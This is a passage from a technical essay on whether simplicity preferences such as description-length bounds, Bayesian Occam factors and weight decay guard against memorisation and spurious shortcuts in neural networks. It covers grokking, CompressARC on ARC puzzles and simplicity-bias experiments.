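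For memorised answers, the bound is useless until the draws have covered nearly the whole table. Each stored answer adds ln(97), or about 4.6, to the numerator. On average, 3,000 draws include about 2,570 different entries, so the bound is at least about 3.9, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only after roughly 43,000 draws, by which time about 99% of the table has appeared in the training data. For any predictor, the bound can fall below 1 only if the predictor's description is shorter than about 1.44 bits per training example.

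If the predictor gets some training examples wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality replaces step 1, and the bound becomes

error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

Like the penalised objective, this bound has one term for fit and one for complexity. But K is under a square root in the bound, so it doesn't give a value of λ for a penalty proportional to K.

The bound has a serious gap as a guard against shortcuts, because it covers only new cases from the same source as the training data. Suppose that in some collection of bird photographs the background always matches the bird, and that a background detector takes 200 bits to describe while a bird recogniser takes 660. After 3,000 photographs the bound is about 0.05 for the background detector and 0.15 for the bird recogniser. Both bounds are correct, and the background detector will do well on further photographs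 from that collection. But neither bound covers a photograph of a duck in a field, where the background no longer matches the bird. The counting argument excludes predictors that fit by luck, which deals with memorisation, but it doesn't exclude predictors that rely on a spurious feature present throughout the source.

### Best fit times an Occam factor

MacKay (1992) reached a similar preference for simplicity from Bayesian statistics in *Bayesian interpolation*. He separated two levels of inference. The first finds the best parameters within each model, and the second ranks the models against each other. The ranking uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a model M, averaged over the parameter values w that its prior allows:

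P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) · P(w | M) dw

If the product inside the integral has one sharp peak, at w*, the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width Δw:

P(D | M) ≈ P(D | w*, M) × [P(w* | M) · Δw]

The first factor is the best fit the model can achieve, and the part in brackets is the Occam factor. If the prior is flat over a range of width R, the Occam factor is Δw/R, the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after the data arrive. Each extra parameter that the data must determine multiplies the result by another such fraction. In a 2011 discussion on a statistics blog, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, MacKay described bits and description lengths as a complementary language for the same ideas.

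Two models can be compared on the earlier false pattern, "white means dog", using a collection of 20 photographs of white animals. Under model A, colour is irrelevant and each animal is a dog with probability ½. Under model B, a white animal is a dog with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible in advance. All probabilities below are in millionths.

| Dogs among the 20 | Model A | Best fit of model B | Occam factor of model B | Marginal likelihood of model B |
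| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 45.0 | 0.22 | 9.8 |

With 12 dogs, model B fits better but has the lower marginal likelihood. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, model A is now about 2.5 times as probable as model B. With 16 dogs, model B is about ten times as probable as model A. A lookup table can fit any list of 20 labels perfectly. If it assigns every list the same prior probability, its Occam factor is 2^(−20), so its marginal likelihood is also 0.95 millionths, no better than coin-flipping.

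A model's probabilities over all possible datasets add up to 1, so a model that can fit many datasets must give each of them little probability. MacKay illustrated this with a sketch that other authors copied, and *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) computed a real version of it for a toy problem.

MacKay applied the same calculation to penalty strength. Since λ corresponds to the width of the prior, each value of λ defines a model with its own marginal likelihood, which can be used to rank the values. His thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), concludes that over-complex and under-regularised models come out as less probable even though they fit the data better. In principle, this settles λ without held-out data. But the result depends on the prior, much as the Occam bound depends on the description language. Doubling R halves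 the Occam factor and leaves the fit unchanged. Like the Occam bound, the marginal likelihood also doesn't show whether a pattern holds beyond the data. With 16 white dogs out of 20, it is higher for the model that uses colour, whether the pattern holds everywhere or only in this collection.

### Sterkenburg's justification of regularisation

Critics object that such arguments are circular, because a preference for short rules helps only if the true rule is short. The philosopher John Norton, for example, holds that people who appeal to simplicity are really relying on specific background facts about the subject. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) tries to justify regularisation without assuming that the world is simple.

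He measures the simplicity of a whole class of predictors, whereas the bound above uses the simplicity of individual ones. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of cases that its members can label in every possible way. If a class can produce every labelling of a thousand photographs, it can fit them whatever the correct labels are, so a good fit is no evidence for it. The VC dimension doesn't depend on how anyone writes the class down, and it can differ sharply from the number of parameters. For example, the class of sine curves sin(αx) has one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

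The procedure he defends is structural risk minimisation. Before seeing the data, the designer arranges classes in a sequence, typically from simple to complex, and gives each a weight v, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The procedure then picks the predictor with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty, which up to a constant factor is

√[(d − ln v + ln(1/δ))/n]

where d is the VC dimension of the class that the predictor comes from.

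Sterkenburg gives a means-ends argument that a designer should trade fit for simplicity. His premises are that this trade is necessary for two guarantees when the available classes are very rich taken together, and that a designer should want these guarantees. The first is that training error is a good indication of error on new cases, which he calls "what you see is what you get". The second is that the chosen predictor is nearly as good as the best one available.

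Sterkenburg acknowledges that the premise about necessity isn't fully proven. He shows that simply minimising training error can't provide the second guarantee for such rich collections, but he has no proof that every other method fails, and he mentions cross-validation as a possible exception.

One objection to the premise about aims is that the guarantees are stronger when an early class contains a good predictor, which looks like the simple-world assumption again. He replies that preferring earlier classes strengthens the guarantees a lot if an early class does contain a good predictor, and weakens them only slightly if none does. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best predictor is in class 25, its guaranteed margin of error is about half what it would be without the preference. If the best predictor appears only in class 100, the margin is about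 2% wider by his formula. The designer can also usually tell when the early classes lack a good predictor, because the chosen predictor will have a high training error or will come from late in the sequence. Either is a reason to start again with different classes.

This is a persuasive but modest reason to regularise in some way. Sterkenburg doesn't claim that the truth is simple or that a simpler predictor is more likely to be true. His argument also doesn't show which sequence of classes is right, since any sequence chosen independently of the data comes with its own guarantees. He doesn't say how far the argument extends to dropout or early stopping, and he leaves for later work the fact that very large networks often generalise with no explicit penalty.

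The argument also assumes that training cases and new cases come from the same distribution, which matters a great deal for spurious features. If the designer's sequence puts background detectors before bird recognisers, the procedure may well return a background detector from an early class with a low training error. By Sterkenburg's criteria that looks like good luck, so the designer would have no reason to start again.

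### Recursive language models outside the training distribution

Yang and colleagues work out what happens to the counting argument when test cases come from a different source than the training data. They analyse a learner that always returns the shortest rule that fits its training data, and compare two ways of presenting a calculation to it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes every intermediate step into one sequence and can read all of it. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, reads only that context, and passes only the answer back.

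The choice between a recursive model and a chain-of-thought model hardly matters in-distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate any rule of the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The description length K and the Occam bound therefore grow by at most about a constant factor.

The shortest rule that fits the training data can fail out of distribution. In the smallest example, the general rule accepts a string if it is a block of zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training data are all strings of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two strings fits the data perfectly. With so few examples to memorise, the list can be shorter than a rule that compares the lengths of the blocks. A learner that prefers the shortest rule would then choose the list and reject 000111,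 which the general rule accepts.

Their main results concern cues in the text around a subproblem. A predictor is invariant if its answer depends only on the subproblem. An invariant predictor that fits the training data also solves the training subproblems correctly when the surrounding text changes, but it may fail on new subproblems.

Suppose the chain-of-thought learner finds a rule for the full sequence that is shorter than the shortest rule for the subproblem alone. Yang and colleagues prove that this rule cannot be invariant. If it were, it would give the same answers when applied to the subproblem alone, so it would be a rule for the subproblem that is shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. There must therefore be a subproblem that the learner solves inside a training sequence but gets wrong on its own.

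They also trained six-layer networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10, and tested them on calculations longer than any in training:

| Length of the calculation, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

In another experiment they planted six cues that matched the answer during training but not in the test, such as an intermediate value the model could copy. Chain-of-thought accuracy was at least 99.7% while the cue held and between 0.3% and 14.7% once it failed. In the test, between 70% and 99% of the chain-of-thought answers matched the answer the cue pointed to. The recursive model, which had no access to the cues, remained at least 86% accurate.

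These experiments measured accuracy, not description length, so they don't establish that the networks relied on the cues because they were shorter. Together with the theorems, though, they suggest that the case for simplicity still holds when the data source changes, provided the learner can't read the misleading cues. Meeting that condition requires someone to know in advance which parts of the input matter, which is easy for nested arithmetic but often isn't for photographs.

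### Solving ARC puzzles by compression

The puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark are a good test of compression as a way of finding rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid, and asks for the output for a new input. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) reports bit counts for one puzzle. A nearly empty model took 18 bits and left 12,359 bits of grid data to describe, with each example counted ten times. The model that solved the puzzle took 127 bits and left 1,711. Adding about 110 bits to the model therefore reduced the remaining data by more than 10,000 bits, and the output grids needed no further description.

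Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a solver called CompressARC that searches for such descriptions by gradient descent. For each puzzle it starts a new network of 76,000 weights from random values and trains it on that puzzle alone, with the answer removed. The network turns a noisy code z into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training minimises

KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids

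where q(z) is the learned distribution of the code and N(0, I) is a fixed bell curve. As in a variational autoencoder, the two terms together approximate a description length. The missing grid does not enter the loss, so the network fills it in according to whatever description of the other grids training has found.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. A standard image network trained only on the example pairs of each puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on that year's competition, lists CompressARC as the third-place paper. It is remarkable that CompressARC generalised at all from so few examples, though its score isn't high. A brute-force search through rules had reached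 40% on the benchmark's private set, and OpenAI's pretrained o3 model had reached 87.5% on another set in 2024.

In at least one puzzle, the compressed code came close to the rule a person would state. The task was to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they were on. After training, the code contained the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, and almost nothing else. In some repeat runs, one of the four necessary parts of the code lost all its information, and the solver then typically missed the answer.

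It is harder to tell how much of the success is due to compression. Liao and Gu designed the architecture by hand for these puzzles, so that it treats all colours, rotations and reflections alike. The standard image network differed in both architecture and objective, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Liao and Gu also gave the cross-entropy more weight than the KL term because that worked well, although a true description length counts bits in both terms equally. They still had to choose the balance between fit and simplicity by trial.

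The count also leaves out the bits in the network's own weights, an omission that Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". At the storage rate that Song and Ye measured for a different kind of network, 76,000 weights could hold about 60,000 bits, while four pairs of ten-by-ten grids take only about 2,700 bits to list. The built-in symmetry makes it harder to store the grids in the weights, because the network can't single out a colour or a direction without information from the code. But in another puzzle, part of the code lost most of its information partway through training while the answer stayed the same, and Liao and Gu believe that the weights had memorised it.

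ARC is also a favourable case for this view, because its designers built each puzzle around a hidden rule that people can work out from a few examples. The general rule is therefore very probably short. Bird photographs are not designed around such a rule, so the general rule for classifying them may not be short.

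## Grokking: weight decay and the move from memorising to a rule

Like the ARC puzzles, addition modulo 97 has the advantage that a short rule certainly exists. Networks trained on part of the addition table often memorise that part first, and only much later start to answer the rest correctly. Power and colleagues reported this in a 2022 paper and called it grokking. In their small transformers, the type of network behind language models, accuracy on the training entries reached about 100% early on. Accuracy on the other entries stayed near chance for far longer, then rose to almost 100%.

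In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) describe a typical run. They trained a small non-transformer network on 20% of the table, or 1,882 entries. By step 1,000 it got every training entry right but only about 20% of the others. Its accuracy on the others passed 99% at step 33,000. The training data stayed the same throughout and training accuracy had no room to improve, so something else must have driven the change.

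The rule these networks end up with resembles a clock face with 97 hours. The network turns each number into angles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn brings the hand back to the start, so the result is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Manir and Rupa looked for this structure in the internal codes their networks used for numbers. In a transformer that had grokked, five frequencies (speeds of rotation) accounted for 98.5% of the strength of those codes. In two non-transformer networks, the figure was about 75%.

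### Output per unit of weight norm

The best-known explanation gives weight decay the main role. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and argue that a network can contain a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit at the same time. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The network gives every possible answer a score. The further the right answer's score is above the others, the more confident the network is and the lower its loss. Even when all the training answers are right, training can still lower the loss by increasing the scores.
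2. Higher scores need larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Training settles where the two pressures balance.
3. Circuits differ in efficiency, meaning how high a score they produce for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).
4. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can keep the same confidence with smaller weights by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Test accuracy rises as this happens.
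5. The rise comes late because the network learns the memorising circuit faster.

A small calculation shows how the weights divide between the two circuits. Suppose the circuits use separate weights, each circuit's output is proportional to its weight norm, and a unit of output requires a norm of 1 for the rule and 2 for memorising. If the rule contributes r units of output and memorising contributes m, the squared weights add up to r² + 4m². For a total output of 10, this sum is smallest when r = 8 and m = 2, where it is 80, compared with 400 for memorising alone.

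The division of output between the rule and memorisation also depends on the network's depth. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. With four layers, the penalty becomes √r + 4√m, where r is the output from the rule and m the output from memorisation. The penalty is then smallest when all the output comes from the rule. Varma and colleagues prove that their model allows both a mixture and a complete takeover. The penalty strength λ affects the total output but not how it is divided, which depends on the relative penalties of the two circuits.

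They tested this explanation in a simulation, using two fixed lookup tables as the circuits and letting training adjust only their strengths. When the generalising table needed smaller weights than the memorising table for the same output but was slower to learn, test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. When it needed larger weights, test loss never fell. When training could learn both tables equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. A penalty could therefore remove a memorised solution just as effectively without the delay that makes grokking noticeable.

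### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why the rule should need smaller weights than memorising by considering what happens when one example is added to the training data. If the network already predicts that example correctly, its weights can stay as they are; otherwise they must grow to fit it. A general rule predicts every new example, so it doesn't need larger weights as the dataset grows, whereas a memorising circuit gets almost every new example wrong and needs larger and larger weights.

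With fewer than about five examples, memorising presumably takes smaller weights than learning the rule. The two take equally large weights at some larger number of examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Below that size, weight decay favours memorising.

To measure the weight norm that memorising and the rule each require, the researchers needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorising networks on random labels. They trained the others on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the clock-like mechanism. As predicted, the weight norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others. It also varied a good deal between runs with different random starting points, and some memorising networks needed less than networks that had learned the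 rule.

The account also predicts, more strikingly, that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113, which has 12,769 entries, until they got every entry right. They then continued training on only a subset of it, with no new or contradictory examples. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed entries fell from near-perfect to near zero. They call this ungrokking. The drop came sharply below a certain subset size, which was almost the same for every weight decay they tried. This is good evidence for the account, because few people would have expected the result without it.

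Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at a middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for a very long time before generalising fully.

The bit count in the first section put the break-even point for addition modulo 97 at about 100 examples. Measured by weight norm, with a slightly larger modulus, the break-even point is apparently well over a thousand. The L2 penalty distinguishes the rule from the table here, but it needs far more data than an ideal bit count would.

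### What λ changes

On the efficiency account, the weight decay strength λ should affect how long grokking takes but not which circuit the network eventually uses. Because training runs are finite, however, λ can determine whether grokking happens before a run ends.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint by three researchers at Clevix, a company in Hanoi, and one at the Banking Academy of Vietnam. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, and tested eight values of λ with ten random starting points each.

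| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean steps to generalise | Squared weight norm when memorised | Squared weight norm afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
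| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

The step counts start at the beginning of training, so they include the time spent memorising. Calculated from the paper's adjusted figures, the delay between memorising and generalising fell from about 12,100 steps at λ = 0.1 to about 1,000 at λ = 1, roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

The arithmetic of weight decay explains this pattern. With learning rate α, each AdamW step multiplies every weight by 1 − αλ, so the squared norm falls by a fraction of about 2αλ. If the loss had no further effect on the weights, the move from the memorised solution's squared norm V_mem to the rule's V_rule would take

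steps ≈ log(V_mem/V_rule)/(2αλ)

In a separate set of ten runs at λ = 1, the squared norms were about 3,900 and 300, so the formula gives a delay of about 1,280 steps. The measured delay averaged 1,000. Truong and colleagues prove a law of this form, up to a constant factor. However, one step of their proof nominally needs a network much wider than 2,000 units, and their network was 128 units wide, so the measurements support the law better than the proof does.

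In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on 1/(αλ) in a much larger experiment. They trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps, each with a different combination of learning rate and L2 penalty. Where αλ was small, the networks had memorised the training data but had not yet generalised when training stopped. At intermediate values they grokked, and with a strong enough penalty they couldn't fit the training data at all.

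Their theory also gives a reason why a network keeps changing after it has all the training answers right. Under an L2 penalty the fit is never exact. For networks trained with squared error, the share of each component of the correct output that remains unfitted is about

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

Here Λ measures how easily the network's current features can produce that component. D describes how the output grows with the weights, and is 2 for their network. With λ = 0.01, a component with Λ = 1 is 2% short, while a component with Λ = 0.02 is 50% short. Even when these shortfalls are too small to make any training answer wrong, they produce a gradient, which in this theory slowly builds the features the rule needs. If λ is too large, decay shrinks the features faster than the gradient builds them. Pracher and colleagues caution that simple linear models, which build no features, can show the same 1/(αλ)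 timing, so the timing alone can't confirm this mechanism.

The runs at the low end of the table may have failed only because Truong and colleagues stopped them at 15,000 steps. If the delay continues to grow in proportion to 1/λ, a run at λ = 0.01 would need about 120,000 steps. Manir and Rupa saw no generalisation in their transformer at λ = 0.01 after 400,000 steps, but that model was slower overall, with a mean delay of about 200,000 steps at λ = 0.1. So neither study establishes a value of λ below which a network would keep memorising however long it trained. This agrees with the comparison in the first section, where any positive λ favours the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well.

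The failures at the high end are a different matter. At λ = 2, the squared norm was already about 600 when the network memorised the data, so decay had nothing left to reduce. At λ = 5, the missing norm suggests that the network never memorised the data in the first place. A penalty can clearly be too strong, but the limit isn't the same in other studies:

- Manir and Rupa's transformer, also trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, generalised in all three runs at λ = 2 and all three at λ = 5. The larger value at first looked best, but with five runs each, λ = 1 and λ = 5 had the same mean delay of 50,800 steps.
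- Manir and Rupa also trained a four-layer non-transformer network with plain gradient descent plus momentum. Its best λ was 0.001. At 0.002 none of the three runs fitted the training data within 60,000 steps, an example of the sudden switches that a later section explains.
- Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a two-layer non-transformer network at values of λ from 1 to 8, and it generalised faster as λ increased. This preprint, from June, shares three authors with the March one that contains the table, so it isn't an independent check.

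The ceiling near λ = 2 is therefore specific to one set-up. The studies differ in architecture, batch size and the share of the table used for training, and none of them shows which difference matters. Even the activation function can affect whether a network groks at a given λ.

The effect of a given λ also depends on the optimiser, so a value from one paper is a poor guide to the right value in another. Truong and colleagues report in their March preprint that, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent shrank the weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything, while networks trained with AdamW grokked in every run. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses Adam with an L2 penalty of 0.001 instead of AdamW's separate decay, and reports that this choice affects its results.

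### Is a small weight norm necessary?

If weight decay works by lowering the norm, a network with a high norm might be unable to generalise. Truong and colleagues tested this in their June preprint, using addition modulo 59. They first measured the norm at which an unconstrained network generalised. In new runs, they let the network memorise the data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the total norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

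| Norm held at | Median steps to generalise |
| --- | --- |
| 0.85 times the usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Until the norm reached about 1.25 times its usual value, each extra 15% roughly tripled the time the networks took to generalise. Nearly all of them still generalised, whatever norm they were held at. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, it would have looked as if none of the networks in the last row could generalise.

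A high norm therefore delays generalisation but doesn't prevent it, at least in the range tested. This is compatible with the efficiency account, because even when the total norm is fixed, shifting it from the memorising circuit to the rule raises the scores and lowers the loss. At a high norm, the loss is probably already so low that the shift gains little, which would explain the slower change.

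The same experiment had much less effect on a transformer with normalisation steps. Holding the norm of one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two. Removing the normalisation restored the strong dependence on the norm. Since normalisation is standard in large language models, the total weight norm is probably a poor guide to what weight decay does in them.

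Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) present a more direct challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained networks on addition and subtraction modulo 107 without weight decay. The networks generalised quickly while their weight norms rose, even when trained on only 20% of the table. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking.

But these networks were trained partly to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without the teacher, networks trained on 30% of the table with no weight decay hadn't generalised after 15,000 steps, while those with weight decay had. The experiment shows that a network can acquire the rule while its norm is rising, but because the teacher had already learned the rule, it doesn't show that a network without a teacher would learn it instead of memorising.

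Other cases are harder to dismiss. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers, including Power and colleagues, saw grokking without weight decay, though it was slower and often much harder to produce. They call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself exerts a weaker pressure in the same direction and that weight decay adds to it, which would explain why grokking slows down as λ falls but still happens at zero. The guess is reasonable, but they didn't test it. The June preprint also cites Golechha, who reported grokking without weight decay on images of digits and on film reviews, again with rising norms.

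The same preprint describes experiments by Notsawo and colleagues in which the penalty favoured sparsity or low rank, as the L1 and nuclear-norm penalties do. The networks grokked, often while their L2 norm grew. This counts against the idea that solutions generalise because their L2 norm is small. It fits a broader version of the efficiency account, in which a penalty works if it is larger for memorising than for the rule. An L2 penalty meets this condition for modular addition once there are enough examples, and apparently other penalties can too.

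### Why the result doesn't extend to spurious features

Grokking is strong evidence for Occam's razor as a guard against memorisation. Weight decay can move a network from a stored table to the general rule long after training accuracy has stopped improving, provided there are enough examples, λ is small enough for the network to fit them, and training lasts long enough. The ungrokking result shows that with too few examples, the same penalty moves a network that already has the rule back to memorising.

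None of these experiments included a spurious feature. The training and test entries came from the same addition table, and no cue worked on the training entries but failed on the test entries. The reasoning behind the critical dataset size also fails for such cues, because it depends on the shortcut getting new training examples wrong, so that each one increases the weight norm the shortcut needs. A background detector gets almost every new bird photograph from the same collection right, so more photographs would add little to the weight norm it needs. If the detector produces more output per unit of weight norm than recognising the bird does, weight decay will strengthen it.

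Tasks involving photographs and language also lack the clean division between memorising and general circuits that makes grokking so sharp. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation assumes only two clusters of circuits, one memorising and one general. In realistic tasks, they expect many circuits that each contribute part of the answer and vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

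## The case that the shortcut is the simpler solution

The opposing view is that the shortcut is the simpler solution. A background colour or a single word is easier to describe than an animal or the meaning of a sentence, so favouring simplicity would favour the shortcut, and a penalty on complexity could make matters worse. The main support for this view comes from experiments that, unlike the grokking experiments, give the network a spurious feature to use.

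*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers cases of this kind from across the field. One classifier recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Larger datasets do not remove such cues, because cows usually do stand on grass.

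In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images by the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared in other positions, because it had learned to use location. They point out that no network could infer from the training images that shape was the intended rule.

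They explain shortcuts by a principle of least effort, where the effort depends on the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser. Least effort is not quite the same as a short description. The location rule is equally short to state for any network, but a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut because it applies the same small detectors at every position.

### Equally predictive features that networks ignored

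To test the view, researchers need features whose simplicity they can rank in advance. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets from such features in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class has high values and the other low values. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so the boundary needs four pieces, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

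In one dataset, one feature was linear and the other 49 were 5-slabs. In another, one was a 5-slab and the other 49 were 7-slabs. Each feature was enough on its own to classify every example correctly. After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled some of the features in the test examples, so that they no longer predicted the label, and measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes. On their measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

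Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the score to 0.5, while scrambling the other 49 left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used those 49 features even though they were predictive. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network trained with 249 complex features and one simple one. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they were large enough and had enough data to learn them.

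They repeated the test with 50,000 training images, each showing a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and replacing the photographs with random ones had almost no effect on their outputs. The photographs were slightly less informative than the digits, since one of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on photographs only. That small gap hardly explains why the networks ignored the photographs almost completely.

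Most of this happened without an explicit penalty. Networks tend to learn simple functions anyway, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this tendency is built into them. Shah and colleagues report that networks trained with L2 regularisation or dropout also relied on the simplest feature. These experiments show that two common penalties do not prevent this reliance, but they do not show that a penalty causes it.

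In fact, the L2 penalty can favour the opposite behaviour. Suppose that 50 linear features each equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A model can produce an output of 1 by giving one feature a weight of 1, or by giving all 50 a weight of 1/50:

| Penalty | One feature used | All 50 features used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 (sum of squares) | 1 | 0.02 |
| L1 (sum of absolute values) | 1 | 1 |
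| L0 (number of non-zero weights) | 1 | 50 |

An L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is spread over every feature, and an L0 penalty is smallest when only one feature is used. Slab features need extra hidden units, so these calculations don't carry over directly to the datasets above. But Shah and colleagues point out that a classifier using all the features would have a larger margin (the distance between the examples and the decision boundary). Small changes to the input would then be less likely to change its answer. The networks could represent such a classifier, but training didn't find it.

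Part of the reason is the order in which networks learn. Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many features of pure noise. After a number of steps that doesn't grow with the number of inputs, the network classifies almost every new example correctly, and its weights on the linear feature are far larger than its weights on the slab. The theorem covers only this early period, so it doesn't establish which solution the network would reach after a long run with weight decay. Grokking shows that the early and final solutions can differ.

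It is uncertain how far the result extends to ordinary data, where the straight pieces needed to recognise a duck, for example, are hard to count. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets.

### Predictive and available features

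A network may also favour a feature for reasons that have little to do with simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls a feature predictive if it usually indicates the right label, and available if the network can easily extract it from the input. On statistical grounds alone, a network should rely on a feature only as far as it is predictive.

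To vary the two properties independently, they generated inputs from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature:

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in a 100-dimensional input. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. Hermann and colleagues fixed predictivity at 90% for the core feature and varied it between 50% and 90% for the shortcut. They varied availability through the ratio α_s/α_c. Raising this ratio makes the shortcut a stronger signal without making it more predictive. In other runs they passed a feature through layers of random nonlinear functions, so that the network had more to undo before it could use that feature.

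Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because the shortcut carries real information about the label. "On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" therefore defines shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, meaning the one that was easier to extract from the input. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. The bias grew with depth, and was small in linear networks and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units.

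They also derived a rule for very wide ReLU networks with two layers. Let μ be the distance from a class's average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations, so that a larger μ means a more predictive feature. The network is then more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time, μ is 1.28, and the formula gives these thresholds:

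| How often the shortcut is right | Availability ratio above which it dominates |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 85% | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 5.1 |

A linear network, by contrast, is equally sensitive to both features whatever the ratio. The thresholds are rough because the derivation assumes tightly clustered classes and approximates the effect of the ReLU. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

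Pictures gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, one larger than the other, and used each shape's colour to carry one of the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This may be why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since they usually fill most of a photograph. In the waterbird photographs, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched it. As the match improved, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved this accuracy.

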